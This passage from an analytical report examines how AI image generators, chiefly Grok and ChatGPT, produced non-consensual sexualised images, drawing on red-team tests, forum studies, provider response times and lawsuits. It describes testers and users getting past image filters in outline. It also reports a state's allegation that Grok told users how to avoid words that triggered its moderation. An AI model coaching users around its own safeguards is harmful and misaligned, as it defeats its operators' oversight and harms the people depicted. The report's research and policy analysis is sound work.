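Chance is one possible explanation, but SpaceXAI could also have changed its filters between the weekend and Axios's test, or Grok could have treated the two accounts differently. Outsiders cannot easily tell which explanation is right, so the Grok result is less certain than the ChatGPT results, where the provider responded and added safeguards.

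It is also unclear how much of the Grok material xAI prohibited. xAI warns users in Grok's terms that the system may respond with sexual situations or violence, depending on their input and chosen features, and Musk has said that Grok should allow some nudity of imaginary adults. A nude picture of an invented woman could therefore break OpenAI's rules and still comply with xAI's. But Grok's refusals to Axios suggest that xAI meant to block at least some of what the prompt produced.

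Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder and chief science officer, told Axios that people could adapt the technique to make deepfakes of a real person. That is plausible, given what Mindgard had shown the BBC on ChatGPT. But Axios did not report a demonstration of this on Grok, so the July finding is not direct evidence that Grok was still making non-consensual images.

### How far small tests can be trusted

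A single forbidden image disproves a provider's claim that it has completely fixed a problem, so small tests are a good way to find incomplete fixes.

These tests cannot measure how common abuse is. Reuters' 82% is the share of its reporters' own prompts that worked, and nobody knows how closely those prompts resembled what Grok's users were asking for. The amount of abuse also depends on how many people try, so even a low success rate can mean a lot of abuse if millions do.

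Testers also choose what to publish. Mindgard sells the kind of testing that uncovers these flaws, so news coverage of an alarming result advertises its services. It is therefore likely to publicize its successes, but not the approaches that failed or how many attempts a success required. This does not make its findings wrong, and the BBC's review of the images is a useful check on them.

Other limits lead tests to understate a problem. Reuters did not ask Grok for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so its results don't show how Grok would have handled those requests. Garraghan told Axios that more testing would probably turn up material that would "trigger police at your door". A tester who succeeded in generating sexual images of minors could be committing a crime, so independent testers have good reason not to check the safeguard that matters most. OpenAI's ban on unsolicited safety testing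 gives them another reason for caution.

Results also go out of date quickly, and a fix that works on one model may not carry over to the next. In October, Kern (2026) reported in *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* that researchers had got past OpenAI's and Google's filters against nude images. According to the report, newer models may be even more vulnerable than older ones. If so, providers would need to retest old flaws with each new model, and a reporter's successful check would be weak evidence about the same service a few months later.

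Tests can also miss harm because of how the testers or providers define it. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026) describes an October test by The Guardian using simulated portraits. Several chatbots, including OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's, removed women's religious head coverings but refused some requests to remove their dresses. The refusals are mildly encouraging about nudification, but the chatbots often treated removing a hijab as an ordinary change of style. Such an edit could be a serious violation for a woman who always covers her hair in public, even though a typical filter would not classify the picture as sexual.

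A better design would use a fixed set of prompts, try each one many times on several services, publish the refusals as well as the successes, and repeat the test months later. A study of political images comes closer to this than most tests of sexual ones. The study, *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026), was done for the Brennan Center for Justice, a US law and policy institute. It repeated disinformation tests from the spring on six image generators and found that only one company had made real safety improvements by October.

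## How fast providers acted, and what users did next

The incidents so far involve Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The table compares their responses by measuring the time from the first report of the problem, public or private, to the company's acknowledgement, its first restriction, and outside evidence that the restriction held or failed. A dash means that the information is not in the public record.

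### Response times in twelve cases

| Case | Clock starts | Acknowledgement | First restriction | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3, Shane Jones's warning | 1 December 2023, private | Case closed the same day; public answer after about 60 days | — | — |
| Designer, Taylor Swift images | 24 January 2024, public | 2 days | Between a few hours and 5 days | 5 days: known techniques had stopped working |
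| Azure, stolen keys | Late July 2024, found by Microsoft | About 5½ months, through a lawsuit | First key revoked, undated | — |
| Grok, first clothing edits | Early May 2025, press | — | After the press report, undated | About 8 months: failed |
| Meta AI, celebrity chatbots | August 2025, press | By publication | Before publication, some chatbots deleted | About 5 months: a Meta model refused different requests |
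| Gemini and ChatGPT, bikini edits | December 2025, press | By publication | — | Weeks later: both refused requests that stated a lack of consent |
| Grok, mass edits on X | 28 December 2025, the date xAI gives | 6 days | 12 days, paying users only | 12 days: failed |
| ChatGPT, nude deepfakes | 28 January 2026, private | — | Undated | Nearly 5 months: another method worked |
| Grok, celebrity edits on X | April 2026, press | Reply restating the rules, undated | — | — |
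| ChatGPT, violent and sexualised images | May 2026, private | About a month, after the BBC's questions | By June | By June: variants still worked |
| Grok.com, celebrity images | June 2026, press | — | Pictures removed soon after | — |
| Grok, Mindgard's technique | July 2026, press | — | — | Days later: mixed results |

The figures in the last column depend on when someone checked each fix. Grok's first fix, in May 2025, may have failed within a week, before anyone tested it, so eight months is an upper limit on how long it lasted.

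How quickly xAI acted depends on the starting date. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) quotes a statement from xAI's successor, SpaceXSI, that it had acted promptly to tighten protections when "bad actors" misused Grok. Counting from the company's own starting date, it took 12 days to introduce a paywall and 17 to block the edits. Counting from the first press report in May 2025, the block took about eight months. New Mexico, which sued the company in December 2026, alleges that employees, testers and users had all warned it repeatedly. According to Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026), the state's press release does not date those warnings.

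### Press coverage and private reports

Companies seem to respond faster to the press than to private reports. Microsoft changed Designer within five days of the Swift images spreading, and Meta deleted chatbots before Reuters published its article. Jones waited about two months for a public answer to his warning, and Mindgard says it got only an automated reply about its second ChatGPT flaw. One likely reason is that reporters set deadlines, and a company looks better if it can say it has already fixed the problem.

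This evidence is weak, however, because only three of the twelve cases began with a private report, two of them from the same security company. None of the three has an exact date for a restriction that could be compared with Microsoft's five days. The sample is probably biased too. If a researcher reports a flaw privately and the provider fixes it within a week, neither has much reason to tell a newspaper, so the private reports that become public are mostly the ones that went badly.

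Press coverage also didn't always make providers act quickly. Google and OpenAI announced no new limit in response to WIRED's report on bikini edits, and xAI took 12 days to act during an international scandal. Microsoft, however, revoked the first stolen Azure key without any press coverage. The immediate victim there was a paying customer, which suggests that risk to the company itself may matter as much as publicity.

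Pressure from business partners may also have influenced how providers responded. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites an April 2026 NBC News report that Apple had threatened to remove Grok from its App Store over sexualised deepfakes. The paper does not give the date of the threat, so it is unclear whether the threat contributed to the limits that xAI introduced in January.

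### Narrow repairs

Several of the fixes were narrow, and most of these failed quickly. Microsoft revoked one Azure key, but the group used others for at least seven weeks. According to Mindgard, OpenAI's June fix for one type of prompt did not stop variants of that prompt.

Designer may be an exception, although some 4chan users claimed to have found new workarounds. B&T's *X-Rated AI-Generated Taylor Swift Images Force Microsoft, X Into Changes* describes users complaining that Designer now gave them generic women instead of the celebrities they wanted. These complaints, from people with every reason to keep trying, support 404 Media's finding that the known techniques had stopped working.

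The broadest restriction in the table's cases was X's 14 January block on revealing edits of real people. It came after the paywall and apparently worked better, at least for the Grok account's public replies. It is the only broad repair to compare with the narrow ones, and one case is too few to show that broad repairs last longer.

"Evaded" is also the wrong word for some of these failures, because users had no restriction to defeat. Ding and colleagues point out that one image model can have several interfaces. X's paywall, for example, never applied to Grok's website or app, as journalists noted the same day. A provider can close such gaps by applying the same rule to every interface, which is much easier than anticipating every rewording of a prompt. Rewording also remained a problem, and Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026)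 reported in June that guides to getting around Grok's restrictions were circulating publicly.

### Which tools people on the forums use

A provider's fix matters less if the people who make these images mostly use other tools. Of three relevant papers from 2026, two measured activity on forums and the third mapped the technology.

*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) studied a 4chan board where people post photographs and ask others to make sexual images from them. The researchers collected 3,661 threads containing 80,366 posts from 27 January to 8 March 2026. They used software to pick out the sexually explicit images and then the AI-generated ones, and a separate detector to look for real photographs in which only the clothing had been changed. They checked 200 videos by hand, found that over 98% were AI-generated sexual content, and then counted all the videos. They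 identified 15,902 images and 8,203 videos.

About 56% of these items showed people who were not celebrities, and 75% of the board's 16,876 requests concerned such people. Cui and colleagues compare the 56% with less than 5% in earlier research and conclude that the abuse has shifted towards ordinary people. Some of that difference must come from the choice of site, since the main site in the earlier research, MrDeepFakes, allowed only celebrities. The 75% figure for requests doesn't depend on this comparison.

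A commercial detector also guessed which model had made each item. It attributed 42.4% of the fully synthetic images to the Stable Diffusion family and 15.3% to Flux, and 66.5% of the videos to Wan and 7.3% to Hunyuan. All of these are open models, which anyone can download and modify. Cui and colleagues also saw cases where people had got around the limits of general-purpose services, but only "in a small number of instances".

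That probably understates the role of hosted services. The researchers left the 2,363 altered photographs out of the attribution because the detector often mistakes them for real pictures. People had been using Grok to make this kind of image by altering photographs of clothed people. The collection also began about two weeks after X's January block.

*It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) covers an earlier period, from 9 June to 21 November 2025. It analyses the text of 282,154 posts from a recurring thread on a different 4chan board, and 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit forums about sexual AI content. Two researchers labelled 400 of the 4chan posts by hand for who was posting, what they were doing and which resources they mentioned. A trained classifier and keyword rules then labelled the rest. The keyword rules, which identified the tools, scored 0.92 out of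 1 on a test sample, but the labels for users' actions scored only 0.68.

On 4chan, Grok accounted for 12.9% of model mentions, slightly more than Stable Diffusion's 11.7%. Medeiros and colleagues infer from this that jailbroken general-purpose models make up a significant part of the activity. But the keyword rules would count complaints that Grok had refused a request as well as reports of success. Many users also did not need to jailbreak Grok, because it often fulfilled plain requests.

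Medeiros and colleagues searched Reddit posts and comments for the names of 54 commercial nudification apps and found them in 3,683, or 4.7% of the total. Two thirds of these contained a referral link, which typically earns the poster credits when someone else signs up or pays.

Ding and colleagues combined more than a hundred sources, including research papers, journalism and laws, into a map of 11 types of technology. They included only technologies whose role several sources could confirm, and they did not count usage. The map covers training data, models, apps, search engines, app stores, advertising, web hosting and payment companies. It groups Grok and ChatGPT with nudification apps, as interfaces that let people use a model without technical skill.

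The papers measured different things, so their percentages cannot be added or averaged:

| Source and unit | Mainstream hosted services | Open models | Dedicated apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues, images and videos on 4chan | "A small number of instances" | At least 58% of fully synthetic images and 74% of videos | Links seen, no share given |
| Medeiros and colleagues, mentions of models on 4chan | Grok, 12.9% | Stable Diffusion, 11.7%; no total given | Counted separately, in 0.1% of posts |
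| Medeiros and colleagues, posts and comments on Reddit | Not measured | Not measured | 4.7% |
| Ding and colleagues, map of technologies | No shares | No shares | No shares |

The categories also overlap. Ding and colleagues note that nudification apps do not disclose which model they run, so some pictures attributed to Stable Diffusion may have come from an app.

Open models clearly dominate posts on the specialised 4chan board that Cui and colleagues studied, but hosted services are not a minor source of sexualised images overall. The researchers found about 590 items a day, whereas the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate for Grok in the winter works out at about 270,000 a day. The figures are not equivalent, because the 4chan items were sexually explicit and many of Grok's pictures showed swimwear or underwear. A difference of more than 400 times still suggests that Grok reached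 far more people than the board did.

### Whether bans and shutdowns moved the activity

The most direct study of displacement, *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), concerns a site that distributed these images. MrDeepFakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, shut down on 5 May 2025 after losing a service provider. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a law against publishing such images. The study treats the two events as one and examines what happened on three other sites.

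The study used a method called synthetic control. For each forum section devoted to deepfakes, it combined other pornographic sections on the same site, weighted to match the deepfake section's activity before the events. This combination was used to estimate what the deepfake section's activity would have been without the events. The data cover 48 weeks, from November 2024 to September 2025.

Activity rose on all three sites. On a site referred to as Website A, the deepfake section had 737 more posts and 111 more newly active contributors a week than estimated. On Website B, the section for AI-generated images gained 103 posts and 11 contributors a week, while sections for fakes and celebrities showed no significant change. The 4chan board that Cui and colleagues later studied gained about 3,300 posts a week. In a hand-checked sample of 1,000 opening posts there, 86% were requests for synthetic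 sexual images of real people.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tested whether chance could explain the increases by repeating the analysis on the comparison sections, as if the events had affected them. The deepfake section on Website A diverged more than any of the others, giving a p-value of 1 in 27, or 0.037. The 4chan test included only ten sections, so the board's p-value of 0.1 was the lowest possible, but it is fairly weak evidence by the usual standards.

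The increases may also have causes other than displacement. Activity on Website A began to rise in mid-March, before either event, and 4chan had been offline for 11 days in April. AI image tools were improving throughout the period, which would have increased posting in sections about AI-generated images without affecting ordinary pornography. With this method, that growth could look like an effect of the shutdown.

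The size of the increases suggests that growth, not just users moving from MrDeepFakes, accounts for a large part of them. MrDeepFakes had 48,734 posts over about seven years, an average of roughly 130 a week. Website A alone gained more than five times that number. Even if MrDeepFakes was much busier near the end, users moving from it probably don't account for all the new posts. The study is good evidence that the shutdown and the law did not noticeably reduce activity on these sites, but weaker evidence that the same users moved from one site to another.

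Some open models stayed available after hosting sites removed them. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2025) counted 34,440 models of celebrities on Civitai, a site where people share modified image models. Civitai banned models of real people in the spring of 2025. Users then re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to a 404 Media report cited by Ding and colleagues. Of the models that Cui and colleagues found through 4chan, nearly all the sexually explicit ones were available from a single archive. The original host had deleted 63% of the archive's models at least once.

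Medeiros and colleagues report that mentions of such resources on 4chan rose briefly in July and August 2025, and suggest that Civitai's ban had pushed people there. Their data begin on 9 June, after the ban, so they don't show how common mentions were before it, and June's count is low partly because the month is incomplete. The re-uploaded and archived files are better evidence of displacement. Still, 5,000 is far fewer than 34,440, so the ban may have made many of the models harder to find.

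Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite older studies in which a ban reduced activity on the platform that imposed it, and others in which the community regrouped elsewhere. MrDeepFakes opened a week after Reddit banned its main deepfake forum in 2018.

### The value of repairing one service

A repair to Designer or Grok probably changes little for skilled and determined users, who can run an open model at home that no provider can withdraw. These users also teach others. Medeiros and colleagues found 71 named 4chan users who began posting generated images after first taking part in other ways, and 40 of them had previously interacted with someone who shared instructions or tools. Such teaching is a plausible way for casual users to become skilled, but it may not have caused the change here, since people who want to make images would seek out the teachers anyway.

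Repairs are worth making mainly because some people won't look for a way around them. Most of the images in Grok's winter surge were made while the tool was free, well publicised and usable with a single reply on X. Output fell considerably once X required payment, even though free alternatives were easy to find. Some users presumably went to Grok's website, but probably not all of them did.

Two studies suggest that people who lose access to an easy tool and ask for help on these forums will often get nothing. In Cui and colleagues' data, only 23% of requests received a matching image. Medeiros and colleagues found a reply with an image or resource for just 3.7% of requests, though they looked only at text and probably missed many such replies. Both figures are likely too low.

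Small obstacles can also change behaviour in related settings. *It Takes a Forum* describes a nudification app that changed its terms in October 2025 so that it could cancel users' reward credits. Mentions of the app on Reddit then fell sharply, although some users moved to other apps, and the study measured promotion, not use. *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (2026) evaluated a new warning message that also offered help. The share of sessions in which people searched for such material again fell by 3.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 5.0) compared with countries that did not get the message. The effect was modest, but the message blocked nothing, and a filter that refuses to make an image is a much larger obstacle.

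Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro are more sceptical that obstacles deter people, noting that illegal online markets have kept growing even though they are hard to find and take some skill to use. Nudification apps are a stronger reason for doubt. They need no skill, can cost as little as six cents an image according to research that Cui and colleagues cite, and may be easy to find through a search engine after Grok refuses a request.

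How much a fix achieves therefore depends on how many casual users switch to a nudification app, and none of these studies followed Grok's users after January. Comparing traffic to nudification sites before and after X's two restrictions would give a rough estimate. If traffic rose by only a small fraction of the fall in Grok's output, most people who stopped using Grok this way probably did not switch to an app.

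## Regulators, courts and new laws

Most of the legal action over these incidents concerns Grok. Britain and the European Union opened cases against X in January 2026, and neither had announced a finding on Grok's images by early December. Several US states and more than a dozen individuals have sued xAI, the company behind Grok. SpaceX bought xAI in February and renamed it SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI) in October, according to Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX Over Grok* (2026). The EU has also passed a ban that can apply to general-purpose image generators.

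### Britain's investigation of X

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act 2023 on 12 January. The Act requires sites where users share content to assess the risk of illegal material, take proportionate steps to keep people from encountering it, and remove it quickly once they know about it. Intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material count as "priority" illegal content.

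On 14 October Ofcom set aside the part of the case about whether X kept children away from pornography, without making a finding. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) reports that accounts whose owners had not proved they were adults could see some age-restricted material, and that X fixed this immediately. The decision did not clear X over Grok's images, because the fault had no direct connection with the reports that started the investigation. Ofcom is still examining X's duties on illegal content. If it finds reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the law, it must issue a provisional notice and let X respond before making a final decision. In October it planned to publish another update before the end of the year.

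Ofcom is investigating X and not xAI because of how the Act defines a regulated service. In February Ofcom (2026) explained that a chatbot is exempt if it meets three conditions: people can interact only with the chatbot and not with other users, it does not search multiple websites or databases for its answers, and it cannot generate pornography. Grok can generate pornography, so the standalone Grok service is not fully exempt, but the resulting duty is to check users' ages. If a man uses Grok's website to make a nude picture of a colleague and keeps it to himself, the duties on illegal content do not apply to the picture, even if making it is a crime. Ofcom therefore said it was "unable to investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service".

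This gap leaves the Act weakest on Grok's website, where xAI's limits were also looser than on the public account.

Two other parts of British law do cover making the picture. Sharing an intimate image without consent was already a crime, and since 6 February 2026 it has also been a crime to create one or ask for one to be created. The new offence did not yet apply in January, which may help explain why Reuters' reporter in London could still get sexualised pictures from Grok that month. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, opened its own investigation of X and xAI on 3 February. It is looking at whether the companies used personal data lawfully and built in adequate safeguards against harmful images.

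In September Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. Those measures concern how images spread on platforms, so they don't seem to close the gap for private use.

### The EU's case against X

The European Commission opened its case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. The case was still pending on 3 December, when *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) called it a stress test for the law. One likely dispute is whether Grok counts as part of X. X's annual risk reports left Grok out, but Vergnolle argues that each version is either part of X's service or a system related to it, so X should have assessed Grok.

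DSA cases can be slow. The European Commission opened a case against Meta in April 2024 and reached preliminary findings on scam advertisements on 3 December 2026, more than two and a half years later (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Meta can now inspect the file and reply before the Commission decides whether to impose a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. At the same pace, preliminary findings in the X case would come in the second half of 2028. But one case is a poor basis for a forecast, and the Commission may give priority to a case that involves images of children.

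### The AI Act's ban

In 2026 the EU added a ban on certain intimate images to its AI Act, and the ban took effect on 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic material showing an identifiable person's "intimate parts", or showing that person in "sexually explicit activities", without the person's explicit consent (text reproduced in Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material.

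A purpose-built nudification app breaks the ban because these images are its intended purpose. For a general-purpose generator such as ChatGPT or Grok, two things must both be true:

- The images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system's design, training or features, and a user can get them without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent the images and to correct misuse that the provider has observed or that others have reported.

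The first condition should be easy to meet for the better-known techniques. After two years of press reports, a provider could hardly argue that it did not expect users to alter celebrities' names or upload photographs of clothed women. The meaning of "reproducible" is less clear for a service that behaves partly at random. A prompt that works nearly every time presumably qualifies, but one that gets past the filters once in 20 attempts might not, even though a persistent user would still get the picture.

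The second condition does not require perfect filters. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of suitable safeguards. But a reasonable safeguard can still fail fairly often, so regulators will have to decide how much failure is compatible with "reliably" preventing these images. The duty to correct reported misuse may prove the most useful part. Shane Jones and Mindgard both struggled to get a substantive reply to their private warnings. If a provider ignores such a warning in the EU, the warning could now be used as evidence against it.

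Under the consent rule, a provider must either collect consent in advance, as OpenAI's Sora did, or block all explicit images of identifiable people. Grok's policy of allowing nudity for imaginary adults appears compatible with the ban, provided its filters can distinguish imaginary people from real ones.

The ban's largest gap is probably edits that put people in revealing clothing. The Act counts an edit as manipulation only if it increases the exposure of a person's intimate parts, which a bikini ordinarily covers. Many of the images in the January counts showed people in swimwear or underwear. On a plain reading, the ban would not have covered a large part of the output that caused the scandal, although it would have covered the nude images that people were making on Grok's website. Regulators may interpret "intimate parts" more broadly, especially for transparent clothing.

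The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to any large company with a turnover above €500 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts, so a small nudification business faces a limit well below €35 million.

A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material. The AI Act's definition of "deployer" excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional reasons. The law therefore puts most of the responsibility on the company that supplies the tool and leaves private users to national criminal law.

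Enforcement of the EU's ban on AI nudification tools had barely begun in the first days of December. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) describes research for Green members of the European Parliament that found nine of the ten most popular nudification sites still accessible on the afternoon the ban took effect. The ten sites had more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they are preventing the spread of such tools. A first-day check is little evidence of how well the ban will work later, but The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the Parliament had warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework to enforce it.

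### American law and the state lawsuits

US federal law deals mainly with publication. The Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026 it has also required sites that host users' posts to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty. Even if the duty had already applied in January, it would not have helped many of the women who reported Grok's pictures that month, because the Act covers nudity and sexual conduct but not ordinary swimwear. The duty also does not require a company to stop its generator from making such images.

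State officials have tried to fill the gap. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of xAI in January 2026 and then sent the company a cease-and-desist letter demanding that it stop the creation and distribution of such images. The letter does not have the force of a court order. That month, 35 state attorneys general wrote jointly to xAI asking for stronger protections.

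The City of Baltimore sued in March under its consumer protection law, The Jerusalem Post reported. Virginia and Oregon were the first states to sue, filing separate but coordinated cases on 23 November. New Mexico followed in December.

*Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) compares the first two state cases. Both states rely on existing consumer protection laws and allege that the companies misled the public about Grok's safeguards. Oregon also argues that offering the tool without adequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice. This second claim is more ambitious because it could succeed even if the companies had promised nothing. Without such a claim, Virginia could lose if a court found the companies' statements too vague to mislead anyone.

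The states say the weak safeguards were deliberate. In a complaint quoted in The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot's generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026), Virginia accuses the companies of removing standard protections to win users for a "lagging product". Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, made a similar accusation in a statement published in *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (Duncan, 2026). Virginia also alleges that its investigators found Grok's moderation inconsistent and that the chatbot told users how to avoid words that triggered the moderation. If Virginia can prove this, it would badly weaken the argument that users defeated Grok's safeguards on their own.

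Minnesota has gone further by regulating the tools directly. Since 1 August, it has banned apps and websites that let people generate non-consensual sexualised images, with fines of up to $500,000. xAI tried and failed to block the law, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026).

### Is the user or the company responsible?

The company blames users and has sued some of them. On the day Virginia and Oregon sued, X's safety team wrote that people who tried to make this material with Grok had knowingly broken the terms of service and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards", according to Claims Journal. In July, Moon (2026) reported in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* that the company had sued a man who used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children. By November it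 was suing at least two people in the United States. Microsoft had also sued people who misused its image service.

There is a reasonable argument for holding the user responsible rather than the company. The user chooses the victim, supplies the photograph and decides what to ask for. Makers of general-purpose tools are not usually responsible for everything customers do with them, and a rule that made them responsible could lead them to block a lot of harmless work. The argument is strongest when a user spends an evening getting around a filter. It is much weaker for the bikini pictures on X, most of which probably came from plain requests that Grok fulfilled.

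Ashley St. Clair, a political commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI on 15 January over images of her that Grok generated. She argues that Grok is a defective product and that the company retaliated by stopping her X account from earning money. xAI countersued and accused her of breaking the platform's terms of service, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Live Coverage*.

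Eight days later, a South Carolina woman filed a proposed class action in a federal court in California. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Breaking down a class action lawsuit filed over Grok undressing controversy* that the woman had posted a photograph of herself fully clothed, and found the next day that Grok had publicly posted a version showing her in a revealing bikini. She wants to represent everyone in the country who was depicted by Grok in a sexualised image without their consent. Her claims include defective design, negligence and the use of her likeness, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*.

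A product-defect claim is useful to the plaintiffs because it concerns xAI's own decisions. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects websites from liability for what other people post on them. *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, March 2026) describes a separate suit by three Tennessee teenagers as a possible test of how far this protection extends. xAI would presumably need to show that the pictures were the users' content to be protected. The plaintiffs can answer that a user supplied a photograph and a sentence, and xAI's model generated the part that caused the harm. The plaintiffs' argument seems stronger because Section 230 covers information that somebody else provides, but American courts have not settled how it applies to generative AI.

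So far the rulings in the class action have been about procedure. In July a judge let the women keep their names out of the case, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. In September the judge refused to pause the case or move it to Texas, as Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reported. X's terms require users to sue in Texas, but KQED reports that one of the plaintiffs is not alleged to be an X user. Uploaded photographs can show people who never agreed to a company's terms, and those terms are a weak defence against their claims.

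The class may also be hard to define, because consent has to be determined person by person. xAI's records could show who requested each picture, but often not whether the person depicted had consented.

Later suits have added other allegations. In August a proposed class action alleged that xAI used Grok's abusive output to train the model further, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. In November Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of the website MuslimGirl, sued over sexualised images of her, some with her hijab removed. Bot Mutiny's *Amani Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI and X Corp. Over Alleged Grok Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports her claim that after she complained, X hid the images from her but not from others. One advantage of civil suits like hers is that a court can consider why removing a hijab was harmful to this woman, whereas the AI Act's ban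 depends on which parts of the body are visible.

Jess Asato, a Labour member of Parliament, brought the leading British case. After she criticised Grok in January, users made fake images of her in a bikini and a fake video of her being drugged before a sexual assault. In June she filed a claim against xAI at the High Court in London for breach of data protection law and misuse of private information. *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that she is seeking damages and, since July, an order for "effective and permanent technical measures" to stop Grok from making such images of her. Her lawyers argue that the way xAI built and trained Grok made the content possible.

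SpaceXSI filed its defence in November and denied liability, as Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026) reported. The company argues that obviously fictitious, AI-generated content cannot breach anyone's right to privacy. Asato's solicitor told Computer Weekly that an image made to look exactly like someone in order to degrade or harm them is a misuse of their private information.

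The company is right that a fake picture does not reveal a true fact about anyone's body, but it can still humiliate a woman when everyone knows it is fake, and people often make such pictures for that purpose. The defence seems weaker against the data protection claim. Data protection law gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected, so false information can still be personal data. xAI may also have processed a real photograph of Asato to make the fake ones.

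A court could fine or imprison the person who asked for a picture and still find that xAI had sold an unsafe tool. Canada's Privacy Commissioner has finished investigating and rejected the companies' claim that users bear primary responsibility. No court appears to have decided the question in the Grok cases yet.

### Would enforcing the existing rules have been enough?

Vergnolle doubts that new legal provisions are the best response when authorities have not vigorously enforced existing ones. The DSA already required X to assess and reduce risks, and the Online Safety Act had required it to deal with illegal content since March 2025. If regulators do not enforce these duties, a further ban may achieve little.

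Whether she is right depends partly on which rules apply to pictures that users make in private:

| Rule | Who must comply | Pictures made privately on Grok's website | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act | Sites such as X | Outside the duties on illegal content; age checks for pornography | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |
| UK data protection law | Companies that process personal data | Covered | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |
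| EU Digital Services Act | Very large platforms such as X | Depends on whether the website counts as part of X | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act ban | Mainly companies that supply AI systems | Covered if explicit | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| US Take It Down Act, removal duty | Sites that host users' posts | Outside | Same as for breaking a Federal Trade Commission rule |
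| Virginia and Oregon consumer law | Companies that deal with consumers | Covered if the company misled people about safeguards | $2,500 (Virginia) or $25,000 (Oregon) per wilful violation |

For the public images on X, Vergnolle's argument is fairly strong. Existing powers also let some governments act quickly. Harrison Dupré's timeline shows that on 2 January India gave X 72 hours to report what it had done about obscene content. It also lists bans on access to X in Malaysia and Indonesia on 11 January, although these may have covered only Grok. X announced its block on revealing edits on 14 January, two days after Ofcom opened its case. The timing suggests that official pressure helped, but X also faced intense press coverage, and nobody outside the company knows which mattered more.

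Blocking a whole network is a crude remedy because it also cuts off millions of people who did nothing wrong. Ofcom can ask a court to order a block, but it says the law sets a high bar because of the effect on freedom of expression. The repair to X's age checks better shows what a regulator can achieve. Ofcom raised a specific fault, and X fixed it immediately, without a fine or a formal finding.

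The case for new rules is stronger for images made in private, because the Online Safety Act gave Ofcom no power to investigate their creation on Grok's website. Data protection law applies to these images, but it is a general law about personal information and sets no specific standard for image filters. The AI Act's ban sets one, although its wording leaves a lot for regulators to decide. The ban also applies to the generator itself, so a company cannot avoid it by moving a feature from a social network to a separate website.

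However, new wording would not have made the British or European investigations any faster, and the bikini pictures are still hard to address under several of the newer laws. Legislators have reason to be careful, because a ban on all edits that show a person in less clothing would also cover ordinary swimwear advertising and virtual fitting rooms. A rule based on consent would address the harm more precisely, but providers cannot tell from a photograph whether the person in it has consented.

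## What developers' own safety tests measured

Under the EU's ban, the test is whether a provider's safeguards "reliably" prevent explicit images of real people. Developers can best judge this because they can run thousands of prompts through their own systems and see what each filter did.

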